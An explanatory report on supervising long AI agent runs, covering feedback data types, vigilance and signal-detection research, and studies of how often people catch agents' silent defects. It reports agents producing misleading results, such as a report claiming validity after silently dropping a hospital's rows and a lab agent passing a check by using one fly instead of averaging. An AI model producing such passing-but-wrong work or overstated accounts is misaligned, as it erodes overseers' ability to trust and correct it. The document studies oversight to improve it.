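# Interfaces for Supervising AI Agents and Collecting Expert Feedback During Long Runs

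## What data do people produce while an agent works, and why does the interface matter?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a terminal, a web browser or a file editor, and reading the results. People usually read a chatbot's whole answer, but an agent can run for hours or days while the person who set the task does something else. Developers still want that person's judgement, because someone has to stop a run that has gone wrong, and a record of where and why an expert stepped in can help train the next model. The interface determines how much of the run the expert can see, how much effort that takes, and which of the expert's judgements are recorded.

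Agents have quickly taken on longer tasks. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents at the company completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. These hours measure how long a task would take a person. An agent may take twenty minutes or two days to do a task that takes a person a day. The research nonprofit METR also measures task length in human time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability.

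### An example run

Suppose a health service gives an agent a table of 40,000 admissions from three hospitals. The agent must clean the table, fit a model that predicts which patients will return within 30 days, and write a short report. It takes one step a minute for eight hours, or 480 steps in total.

At step 32 the agent finds that many rows lack a body weight and deletes them. Hospital C never records weight, so all of its 11,000 admissions are lost. The model fits the remaining 29,000 rows well, and the report presents the result as valid for all three hospitals. Such a mistake is called a silent defect because no failed test, error message or other visible signal reveals it.

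The harness is the software around the model. It runs the deletion command, returns the output and manages what the model sees. The trajectory is the full ordered record of the agent's actions and the observations that followed them. The Tencent Hy Frontier Team, in *UI-Mate* (2026), a report on an agent that operates desktop programs, writes it as

τ = (x, o₁, y₁, …, o_T, y_T),

where x is the instruction, o_t is what the agent observes at step t (for UI-Mate, a screenshot) and y_t is the model's response, made up of some reasoning and an action. One response may bundle several operations, which all run before the model gets a new observation. A step is therefore one decision by the model and may contain many clicks or commands.

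A person rarely sees the trajectory, only a trace, which is the part or rendering of it that an interface shows. If the screen displays "Data cleaned" beside a green tick, that line is the trace of the first hour's work, and it doesn't show the deletion.

The agent context is everything in the model's input when it chooses its next action: instructions, history, files, retrieved text and summaries. In a long run it soon holds less than the trajectory, because the input has a size limit. *Interaction As Intelligence Part2* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes APOLLO, a system for collecting training data from long research runs. Once the record passes 100,000 tokens (word fragments), a summary replaces the older half, a process called compaction. At 400 words a step, the example run would reach that limit at about step 190, and step 32 would be in the half that the summary replaces. If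 the summary keeps only the words "removed incomplete rows", the agent can no longer report what happened to Hospital C without going back to the files.

The files are part of the environment state, the actual condition of what the agent acts on. The cleaned table contains two hospitals regardless of what the trace displays or the context retains. The UI-Mate team judges success with a program that inspects the computer's final state, because the trajectory alone does not establish whether the task succeeded.

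### Eight kinds of human data

People can contribute to such a run in several ways, at very different prices.

| Kind of data | In the example run | Cost to the expert | What it can teach a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The expert does the whole analysis while software records it | Hours or days | A complete procedure, including habits that nobody writes into instructions |
| Approval | The expert allows or refuses the deletion before it runs | Seconds to minutes, plus an interruption | Whether one action was acceptable, seldom why |
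| Plan edit | The expert adds "count rows per hospital after each cleaning step" to the plan | Minutes, before most of the work | Priorities and constraints |
| Correction | The expert writes "restore those rows, Hospital C does not record weight" | A sentence, plus the reading it took to find the error | What was wrong and what to do instead |
| Takeover | The expert pauses the agent, restores the rows by hand and returns control | Minutes to hours of direct work | How to recover from a state that the agent produced |
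| Step label | The expert marks step 32 as wrong | Enough reading to judge that step in its setting | Where the run went wrong |
| Comparison | The expert picks the better of two reports | Reading both | Relative quality, where an absolute score is hard to define |
| Final verdict | The expert accepts or rejects the finished work | Little if the result is easy to check, a great deal if not | Whether the run as a whole succeeded |

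Demonstrations are among the most expensive data that people produce for agents. In *ScaleCUA*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) assembled a large open dataset for agents that operate computers. They describe manual collection as high in quality but prohibitively expensive, and automated exploration as scalable but noisy, so they combined the two. Their trajectories average 9 steps, and the human-recorded datasets they list for comparison average between 5.5 and 15.3, so the method may not work for trajectories of 480 steps.

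A recording also omits the expert's thinking. The human recordings used in *UI-Mate* contain actions but no reasoning, so a second model adds the reasoning afterwards without changing the actions. The trained agent therefore imitates something that is partly a guess at what the expert was thinking. The recordings are still costly enough that the team repairs damaged ones where it can.

Knowing the procedure helped an agent on 33 office tasks. Giving the agent one demonstration during the run raised its strict success rate from 17.2% to 35.4%. The demonstrations came from a strong agent's successful runs on the same tasks, so the result does not show how much a human recording of a similar task would help.

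A final verdict gives the model a single yes or no for all 480 steps. Training only on that outcome penalises the sound steps of a failed run as much as step 32. Labels on individual steps can separate them. *HINT-SD* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, cites earlier research that found intermediate labels more informative than final outcomes alone. It also argues against analysing every turn, since most turns are already correct or irrelevant, and uses a model to pick out the failed steps and write a correction for each. Being selective matters more when the labeller is a human expert. One label on step 32, with a sentence of explanation, probably teaches the model more than marking the other 479 steps correct.

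In APOLLO, Fu and colleagues collect corrections by having annotators step in when the agent drifts and asking them for advice that will carry over to other tasks. If the agent is stuck on a configuration file, the annotator should teach it to read the documentation and write the file, not paste in a finished one. The researchers trained the open model GLM-4.5 on runs from 18 tasks and tested it on a benchmark of 20. It scored 21.86 on average after training on runs with human advice, 12.66 after training on runs without it, and 11.85 before either training. The abstract reports a 28% gain from human interaction, but the scores with and without advice imply 73%. One task, on which the score rose from 22.90 to 75.69, accounts for about a quarter of the gain over the original model, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the results favour training with expert advice.

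### Three positions of the person

Which of these data an expert can give depends on where the expert stands in relation to the run.

One option is an approval gate, which makes the agent wait until a person allows each action. The expert then sees the deletion command before it can do any harm, but also has to answer 480 requests. At 20 seconds each, these take 2 hours and 40 minutes, spread so evenly over the day that the expert can do little else, and the agent sits idle whenever the expert leaves the desk. The expert may also see a harmful command and miss its consequences, because deleting rows with missing values looks like routine cleaning to anyone who has not checked which rows they are.

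An expert who watches a run and steps in only when something looks wrong produces corrections and takeovers. In APOLLO, the annotator can consult the trajectory, the terminals, recent file changes and past searches, and can type advice at any moment. The software holds the message and delivers it with the agent's next observation, so it doesn't interrupt the model's reasoning. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for people who run several agents at once, in which a typed message interrupts the agent's current turn instead. Under either design, the expert needs to notice problems early, because a correction that discards eight steps of work at step 40 can discard hours of model fitting at step 400.

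Reviewing after a run lets experts choose when to work and take as long as they need, and it suits step labels, comparisons and final verdicts. By then, though, an early error such as a faulty table can affect every later step, and if the agent has sent an email or changed a live database, the review comes too late to prevent the harm. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also notes that apparently complete assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers the company's figures for January to July 2026, reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. Many of those tasks might have failed if people had waited until the end to review them.

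### Measuring the effort

Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task demands. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After the task, the person rates it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original procedure, each rating r_i runs from 0 to 100. The person then picks, from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a scale is picked is its weight w_i, and the overall score is Σ w_i r_i / 15. Many later studies drop the weights and average the ratings.

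Zhao and colleagues had eight participants answer questions about agent trajectories, using AgentGUI for one trajectory and an existing dashboard for another. In response to workload questions adapted from the NASA-TLX, participants reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI. They also took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, and answered 93% correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, although one score of 50% pulled the dashboard's average down.

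Comfort and accuracy moved together in that trial, but they don't have to. The questionnaire measures how hard the work felt, and even its performance scale records the person's own opinion. A reviewer who sees the green tick beside "Data cleaned" and moves on will report a low workload and a job well done, even though 11,000 patients are missing from the data. A low workload score is a good sign only when there is also evidence of effective oversight, meaning review that finds and fixes the error.

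### Why nobody can read everything

A supervisor could read the whole trajectory, but this can take longer than the run itself. Suppose each of the 480 steps in an eight-hour run produces 400 words of reasoning, commands and output, or 192,000 words in total. At 240 words a minute, a fair pace for plain prose but an optimistic one for code and logs, reading them would take 13 hours and 20 minutes. At 100 words a step, it would still take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

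The ratio of reading time to running time matters more than the total reading time. On the main assumptions, an agent produces 24,000 words per hour and a person reads 14,400, so each hour of agent work takes 1 hour and 40 minutes to read. The reader keeps pace only if steps average 240 words or fewer, and at 240 has no time for anything else. The AgentGUI trial suggests that these assumptions are plausible. At the trial's pace of 90 seconds per question, which participants reached with guidance on where to look, answering one question about each step would take 12 hours.

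Most heavy users run more than one agent at a time. The Russian technology site iXBT, reporting OpenAI's November figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts agent use at 5.7 "agent workdays" of eight hours, or 45.6 hours in total, per researcher per day. By mid-October more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at the same time. At the ratio above, one researcher's 45.6 hours of daily agent work would take 76 hours to read. If a better display cut that time by 38%, as AgentGUI did for its questions, 47 hours would remain.

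So experts have to skip most of what agents do. Zhao and colleagues point out that studying traces uses up time that delegation was supposed to save, but an expert who doesn't study them loses the chance to improve the agent. In the example, an expert who reads a random tenth of the steps spends 80 minutes and has a one-in-ten chance of reading step 32. The chance of catching the error is lower, because the expert must also recognise the deletion as a mistake, and people get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch.

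Experts who follow a run less closely also know less of what they need to correct the agent. An expert who first looks in at step 400 has to work out which file lost its rows, which results depend on that file and what the agent has tried since. Someone who followed the cleaning stage would already know most of this. Spending fewer hours on a run therefore makes experts both less likely to notice an error and less able to say what should happen instead.

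An interface can make better use of the expert's few minutes by changing what they spend them on. If it showed the number of rows per hospital before and after each change to the table, the loss of 11,000 admissions would appear on one line. An expert could read that line in seconds, but it would help only if they looked at it and knew that Hospital C should be there.

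## What happens to attention when people watch a mostly reliable machine?

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reasons to concentrate, but the longer a flight lasted, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. His experiments began the study of how people watch for something that rarely appears.

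Mackworth sat observers in front of a blank dial whose pointer moved 0.3 inches every second. Occasionally it jumped 0.6 inches, and the observers had to press a key when they saw this. At most one movement in a hundred was a double jump. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, detection accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals over time the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance*, See's 2014 review for Sandia National Laboratories, reports that in typical studies the decline ends after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15.

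*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) summarises several remedies that Mackworth also tried. A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. A telephone message telling observers to try harder improved their performance sharply, although waiting for the call had made them worse overall. Telling them in advance to expect more signals during a supposedly dangerous period had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) attributes the call's benefit to the interruption, since urging people to be attentive did nothing by itself. A banner that asks reviewers to check carefully is therefore unlikely to help much.

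### Seeing an error and reporting it

A reviewer who lets an error through may not have noticed anything, or may have noticed something odd and decided it wasn't worth reporting. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. It assumes that every step of a run raises some suspicion and that faulty steps raise more on average than sound ones, though the levels overlap. The reviewer flags a step when their suspicion exceeds a personal threshold, called the decision criterion.

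The hit rate H is the share of faulty steps that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound steps flagged by mistake. Sensitivity, the ability to tell faulty steps from sound ones, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A common measure of the criterion is c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2. It is zero for a reviewer with no leaning either way and rises as the reviewer becomes more reluctant to flag.

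Suppose the 480-step hospital run contains 20 faulty steps, and two reviewers are equally good at telling them from the other 460.

| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate, F | 5% | 1% |
| z(F) | −1.64 | −2.33 |
| Hit rate, H | 80% | 56% |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| Criterion, c | 0.40 | 1.08 |
| Faulty steps flagged | 16 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
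| Sound steps flagged | 23 of 460 | 5 of 460 |

The strict reviewer can see the errors as well as the lenient reviewer but lets nine through instead of four. A manager who checks only the flags would probably still prefer the strict reviewer, because about 70% of that reviewer's flags are correct, compared with 41% of the lenient reviewer's.

Which criterion is better depends on what mistakes cost. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, a reviewer should flag a step when the evidence favours "faulty" over "sound" by more than

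β = (sound steps / faulty steps) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

With 23 sound steps for each faulty one, the lenient criterion is right if a missed error is about 8.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and the strict criterion is right if a missed error is about 1.6 times as bad. If a false alarm wastes two minutes and a missed error removes 11,000 patients from a study, even the lenient reviewer flags too few steps.

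Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether sensitivity or the criterion changes during a watch. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion became stricter but sensitivity did not fall. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, using a different clock task, found that sensitivity did fall. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies seemed to settle the argument in favour of a widespread loss of sensitivity, with an average effect size of 0.73.

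In 2016, however, Thomson and colleagues argued that some of this loss could be an artefact. If an observer makes almost no false alarms at the start, a stricter criterion can lower only the hit rate, which lowers the calculated d′ even if sensitivity hasn't changed. To test this, they asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals, and also gave one group some words for other animals, which drew more false alarms. When they compared only the targets with these close alternatives, the loss of sensitivity disappeared, but the shift to a stricter criterion remained.

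Critics have replied that Thomson's group ignored much of the older literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree that sensitivity may really decline in some tasks. People may also sometimes stop looking altogether. A 2021 study found evidence of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and lapses of attention. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work with the same method confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses.

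A clearer display will therefore solve only part of the problem. Reviewers also need a reason to report doubtful cases and something that restores their attention when it lapses. In some experiments covered by See's review, feedback during the watch or lighter penalties for false alarms raised the number of correct detections.

### When errors become rare

People's criterion for reporting a signal may shift because they learn how rare signals are. In 1978 A. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that observers at first reported more signals than there were, then adjusted their reporting rate closer to the true rate. The adjustment was sensible given what they had seen, but it made them miss more signals.

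Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun varied how often signals appeared. They showed observers a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger than the others. Across conditions, the share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When signals were more common, people caught a larger share of them but also gave more false alarms. Sensitivity didn't change with time on task.

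Visual search shows a similar pattern, even when people have unlimited time for each image. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a rough imitation of baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. People who rarely find a target need more evidence before they report one, and they give up searching sooner.

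Expertise doesn't remove the effect. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added known cases to the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a set where half the cases were positive.

A better agent makes errors rarer, which probably makes its reviewer worse at catching them. Fewer errors can still get through overall. If an agent improves from 20 errors per run to 5, and its reviewer slips from catching 80% of them to 56%, the number that reach the user falls from 4 to 2.2. That is a 45% reduction, compared with a 75% reduction in the errors the agent makes.

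Practice on material with many errors may help. The National Academies cite several studies in which observers who trained with frequent signals did better afterwards than those who trained with rare ones, regardless of how often signals appeared later. A team could start new reviewers on runs it knows are bad, and later plant known errors to keep errors from becoming too rare.

### Exhaustion or boredom

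Researchers disagree about why attention declines. In one group of theories, watching is hard mental work that uses up a limited capacity faster than it recovers. In another, the work demands too little, so the mind wanders or loses track of the goal.

Several findings are consistent with the idea that attention declines because people become exhausted. People often rate the workload of these apparently easy tasks as high on the NASA-TLX. Performance tends to decline more steeply when events come faster. When Harry Jerison asked observers to watch three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Other experimenters have found that rest restores performance better than a change of task does.

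The recovery after Mackworth's telephone call is harder to explain in this way, because a short message gives a tired mind no time to recover. Jack Adams and his colleagues found little or no decline when people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours, although the observers missed many signals throughout. Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras reported in 2011 that two very brief switches to another task prevented the decline during a long watch. The psychologist Brian Shackel kept up his score on the clock test through several nights without sleep. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* retells his explanation that he had been pacing the room and counting clicks, which he found easier than sitting still and watching.

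The two explanations sometimes call for opposite designs. An interface for exhausted reviewers should give them less to read, ask fewer questions and let them stop, while one for bored reviewers should give them more to do. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once, in proportions that vary with the task. The National Academies add that extra mental demand helps only up to a rather low level, and then performance gets worse again.

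Replacing some passive reading with a small active task therefore seems safer than adding the task to the existing reading. An interface could hide 20 routine cleaning steps and ask the expert how many rows each hospital should have left before showing the actual numbers. Answering takes less time than reading the steps and is hard to do while thinking about something else.

### Trusting the machine and losing the thread

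Mackworth's observers could rely only on their own eyes, whereas a person supervising an agent is watching a system that usually gets the job right. The supervisor usually has other work to do as well.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied this with a flight simulation. Volunteers kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system handled the engine gauges, and they had to step in when the system failed to correct a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. Volunteers with the constant system caught about a third of its failures, compared with about 82% for those with the variable system. People monitored the gauges well when that was their only task.

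People often check a machine less often than its failures warrant, which is usually called automation complacency. Someone with three tasks has good reason to look least at the one that seems to run well on its own, so this behavior need not be laziness, even though the name suggests it. An expert who runs four agents is in much the same position. The expert will look least at the agent that has caused no trouble all morning, and is therefore least likely to notice a silent defect in that agent's work.

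The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 essay on industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then rely on people to handle whatever they couldn't automate. Operators who seldom run the plant by hand lose the skill to do it, yet they have to take over in the situations that need the most skill. Bainbridge also pointed out that when a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more factors more quickly than its operator, the operator can't repeat the calculation in time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Her essay draws on experience in industry and reports no new experiment.

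In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task to different degrees with an expert system, an early kind of decision-making software, and then made the system fail. Participants who had relied on more automation understood the situation less well and took longer to make decisions after the failure. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. It was less severe when people stayed involved in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

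An expert who first checks the run at step 400 has the same difficulty, even when fully alert. The finding is also evidence against designs in which an agent works alone for hours and then asks for a quick decision. An expert who chose the rule for missing weights at step 30 has less to reconstruct later than one who only watched the agent choose it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this older research to AI agents and adds a risk that Bainbridge's plants didn't have. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next model. If tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training could produce more of them, making careful review even harder. The paper offers this as a possibility and doesn't measure it. Bad labels could arise even without tired reviewers. If a developer treats every unflagged step as correct, the nine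 faulty steps that the strict reviewer in the table left unflagged become training examples labelled as correct.

### Breaks, shifts and tired reviewers

The evidence for breaks is stronger than for most remedies. In a 1958 experiment by H. M. Jenkins, observers watched a clock and also responded to flashes of light. Without interruptions, they detected fewer signals and reacted more slowly as time went on. Interruptions of 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced both effects and took up about a tenth of the session. European aviation rules similarly limit X-ray screeners, normally to 20 minutes of continuous viewing.

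Nobody has established the best schedule for reading agent traces. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long runs among several people, but they don't test them. Twenty-minute sittings are a reasonable starting point. The expert who spends 80 minutes reading a random tenth of the hospital run could do it in four sittings with five-minute breaks between them, and finish in 95 minutes.

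Reviewers who take a break in the middle of a confusing sequence may lose track of it, so breaks probably work better between stages than when a timer runs out. Rotating reviewers during a long run has the same drawback, because a replacement who joins halfway through has to learn the run's history first. Rotation suits a queue of separate steps that need labels, because each reviewer can start afresh.

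A second reviewer may be a better use of the extra hours. See's review includes evidence that pairs of observers detect more targets than single observers. If two strict reviewers each catch 56% of errors independently, together they catch 81%, with about 2% false alarms. The lenient reviewer catches as many errors but raises more than twice as many false alarms. Real pairs will catch fewer errors, because both reviewers are likely to miss an error that looks like routine work.

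Studies of fatigue in expert review have mixed results. Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues (2010) had 40 radiologists and trainees look for fractures before and after a day's work. Their accuracy fell slightly, from 0.885 to 0.852, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 clinicians who received automatic reminders. The likelihood of accepting a reminder dropped by 30% with each additional one in the same visit. But the clinicians didn't become less responsive to new kinds of reminders over the following months, so the load at a given moment seems to have mattered more than gradual fatigue.

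In the largest study, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024) examined the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women, and found no decline in performance during a session. As the session went on, the experts worked faster, gave fewer false alarms, and detected cancers about as well as before. The evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite for fatigue among people who review AI agents is mostly developers' own accounts, such as complaints that they have stopped paying attention to what they approve.

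### From a clock to a trace

The mammography result is a good reason not to apply the half-hour limit directly to trace review. Mackworth's double jump vanished within a second, so observers missed it if their attention lapsed at that moment. A mammogram stays on the screen, as does the log of a finished run, and Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline when the signal remains visible. For an expert, following commands live is much more like Mackworth's task than reading them afterwards at a comfortable pace.

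Text on a screen doesn't fully prevent attention from declining, though. In an experiment for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 52 people spent two hours watching a simulated air-traffic display with 16 targets, each labelled with letters and numbers. There were ten label changes every half-hour, and participants took longer to notice them as the session went on.

The effects of rarity and trust are more likely to carry over. The low-prevalence effect appears in radiologists as well as volunteers, and even when people can study the images for as long as they want. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks and a steady, reliable machine, and heavy users of agents work under similar conditions. The exact percentages won't transfer, because an agent's errors differ in kind and difficulty. Experiments with agents can measure how often reviewers catch those errors.

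Judging an agent's trace takes knowledge that the clock test hardly required. Everyone in Mackworth's laboratory knew what a double jump looked like, and with enough practice people can learn to spot simple signals almost automatically. Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider found in 1981 that such practised detection stayed stable throughout a session, while detection that needed deliberate thought declined. Faulty steps in a trace have no standard appearance that people could practise spotting. The deletion at step 32, for example, is an ordinary command that is wrong only because of how Hospital C keeps its records.

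Teichner (1972) compared 37 vigilance studies with simple signals and found that performance depended mainly on the nature of the signal and on how well people could detect it before the watch began. A reviewer who has never heard of Hospital C's missing weights starts with almost no ability to detect the problem. Without that knowledge, the lenient reviewer in the table would flag step 32 about 5% of the time, the same rate as for sound steps, no matter how many breaks the schedule allowed.

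## How often do people catch an AI agent's mistakes?

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which programmers supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained planted errors. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

Each of the 36 participants used the agent to write six short Python functions, such as one that adds up a member's charges and refunds. Two of the functions were correct, and two failed automatic checks and had a comment that pointed to the fault. The other two broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants could read, edit and run the code or question the agent, and the code had to pass the checks before they could move on.

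The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, so participants knew a pass didn't prove the code was right. They still submitted 43 functions with silent defects. For 34 of these (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. When the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, 9 of 12 participants fixed it. Only 1 of 12 fixed a function that was supposed to merge overlapping class times but also merged classes that followed one another without overlapping. Average confidence was above 4 for both tasks. The paper doesn't report how often participants changed code that was already right, so it can't show whether people missed the defects or noticed something odd and left it unchanged.

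### Feeling careful and being careful

Dissanayake and colleagues separate three meanings of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as rereading the requirements, running the code on new inputs or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

Participants' confidence was almost unrelated to how effectively they oversaw the agent. In the first round of three tasks, it averaged 4.30 when they fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they didn't. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People who generally gave themselves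 high ratings did not check more than people who gave themselves low ones. A manager therefore can't find the most careful reviewer by asking everyone how careful they were, though a drop below someone's usual rating may be a warning.

Visible activity was also a poor guide to whether participants would fix the silent defect. They spent 62% of the time without typing on tasks where they fixed it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They also took 10.8 minutes on average when they succeeded and 5.8 when they failed, though they probably spent some of the extra time repairing the defect after finding it.

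The researchers recorded eye movements with smart glasses and heart and breathing measures with a watch. Across all silent-defect tasks, participants' eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed the defect (147) than when they missed it (167). Among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another, the difference was reversed. The heart and breathing measures did not differ reliably between good and bad reviews, and mostly showed people relaxing as the session went on. An interface that used these signals to decide when a reviewer had stopped paying attention would often be wrong.

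### Where the checks went wrong

Participants did more than the required checks on 65 of the 71 tasks, so only a few of the missed mistakes came from doing just those checks. The researchers traced how far each review got.

| How the review failed | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| The participant checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
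| The participant tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 misses, the participant never tested a particular requirement. In the refund task, rerunning the supplied example or running a sensible test of cancelled charges wouldn't necessarily expose the defect. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it immediately, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, a person has to ask what could be wrong with refunds.

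More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that knowing the work matters more than being familiar with the tool, as it would for a reviewer who needs to know how Hospital C keeps its records.

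After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Every participant got this feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice. One participant said the results had suggested "a trap in the questions". People who suspect a trap will probably check more carefully than people doing ordinary work.

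### After a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. A visible failure may make people more suspicious of what the agent does next, but a single success seems to have been enough to remove that suspicion. This would fit the earlier findings on complacency with reliable machines.

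The evidence is weak, though. The 11 tasks came from only six people, who had the same order of conditions in both rounds. Even if all 11 had been independent, one success would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 41%. The tasks also varied in difficulty. A comparison that adjusted for this still found a difference (p = .020), but Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, not conclusive.

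Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so the rise to 50% right after a failure was modest. The paper reports an overall rate of 40% after a failure, although combining the two subgroups gives 37%. Both figures are close to 39%, so seeing the agent fail did not make people better reviewers for the rest of the round.

### How people review agents at work

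Participants in lab studies have little to lose if their code is wrong, and some said so. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used agents for professional work, most of whom had at least seven years of programming experience. They conducted the interviews in July and August 2025, before agents took on many of the longer tasks they do now.

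The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They listed actions it must not take, worked on its plan and split large jobs into small ones that were easy to test. They rarely watched it work. Some had found that correcting an agent mid-run didn't work, so they stopped it and restarted it with better instructions. Because they delegated small tasks, a quick look at the end was often enough, but it may not be for an eight-hour run.

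The developers talked most about reviewing finished work, where they relied on four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was right. They skimmed summaries and changes for anything odd. In unfamiliar areas, they tended to trust the agent. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

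The people interviewed didn't use these shortcuts everywhere. One developer read every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Interviews can't measure how many errors got through, and 12 of the 17 people worked at the same company as the researchers. In the coding experiment, participants who had a passing test result let through 61% of the silent defects, which gives some idea of the risk of trusting a pass.

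A correct result can also hide a bad method. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the allowed margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

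Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher had a quick check for such an analysis, which was to plot the positions of the left and right legs. These should alternate when a fly walks, and if they don't, an earlier step went wrong. But some errors don't show up in this plot. For example, Python starts counting at zero and MATLAB starts at one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame without causing an error message.

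Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight requires knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing enough of its actions, having control over its behaviour, and being able to intervene in time. They argue that developers tend to provide ways to intervene but neglect the knowledge and the view of the system's actions. Without these, people may not know when to pause the system. Their cases show how such errors happen in one laboratory, but not how common they are.

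### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

Supervision can also protect people from harm without making them more aware of it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues studied dark patterns, web designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. Twenty-two participants each completed eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on eight others. Each task's website contained one of 16 dark patterns. For the supervised tasks, participants watched a recording of the agent; letting it play counted as approval, and skipping the rest counted as disagreement.

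On average, people avoided 72% of the 16 manipulations when they worked alone and 85% when they oversaw the agent. Avoidance was higher with oversight on ten tasks, tied at 100% on four and lower on two, although Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped on 14 of the 16. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people.

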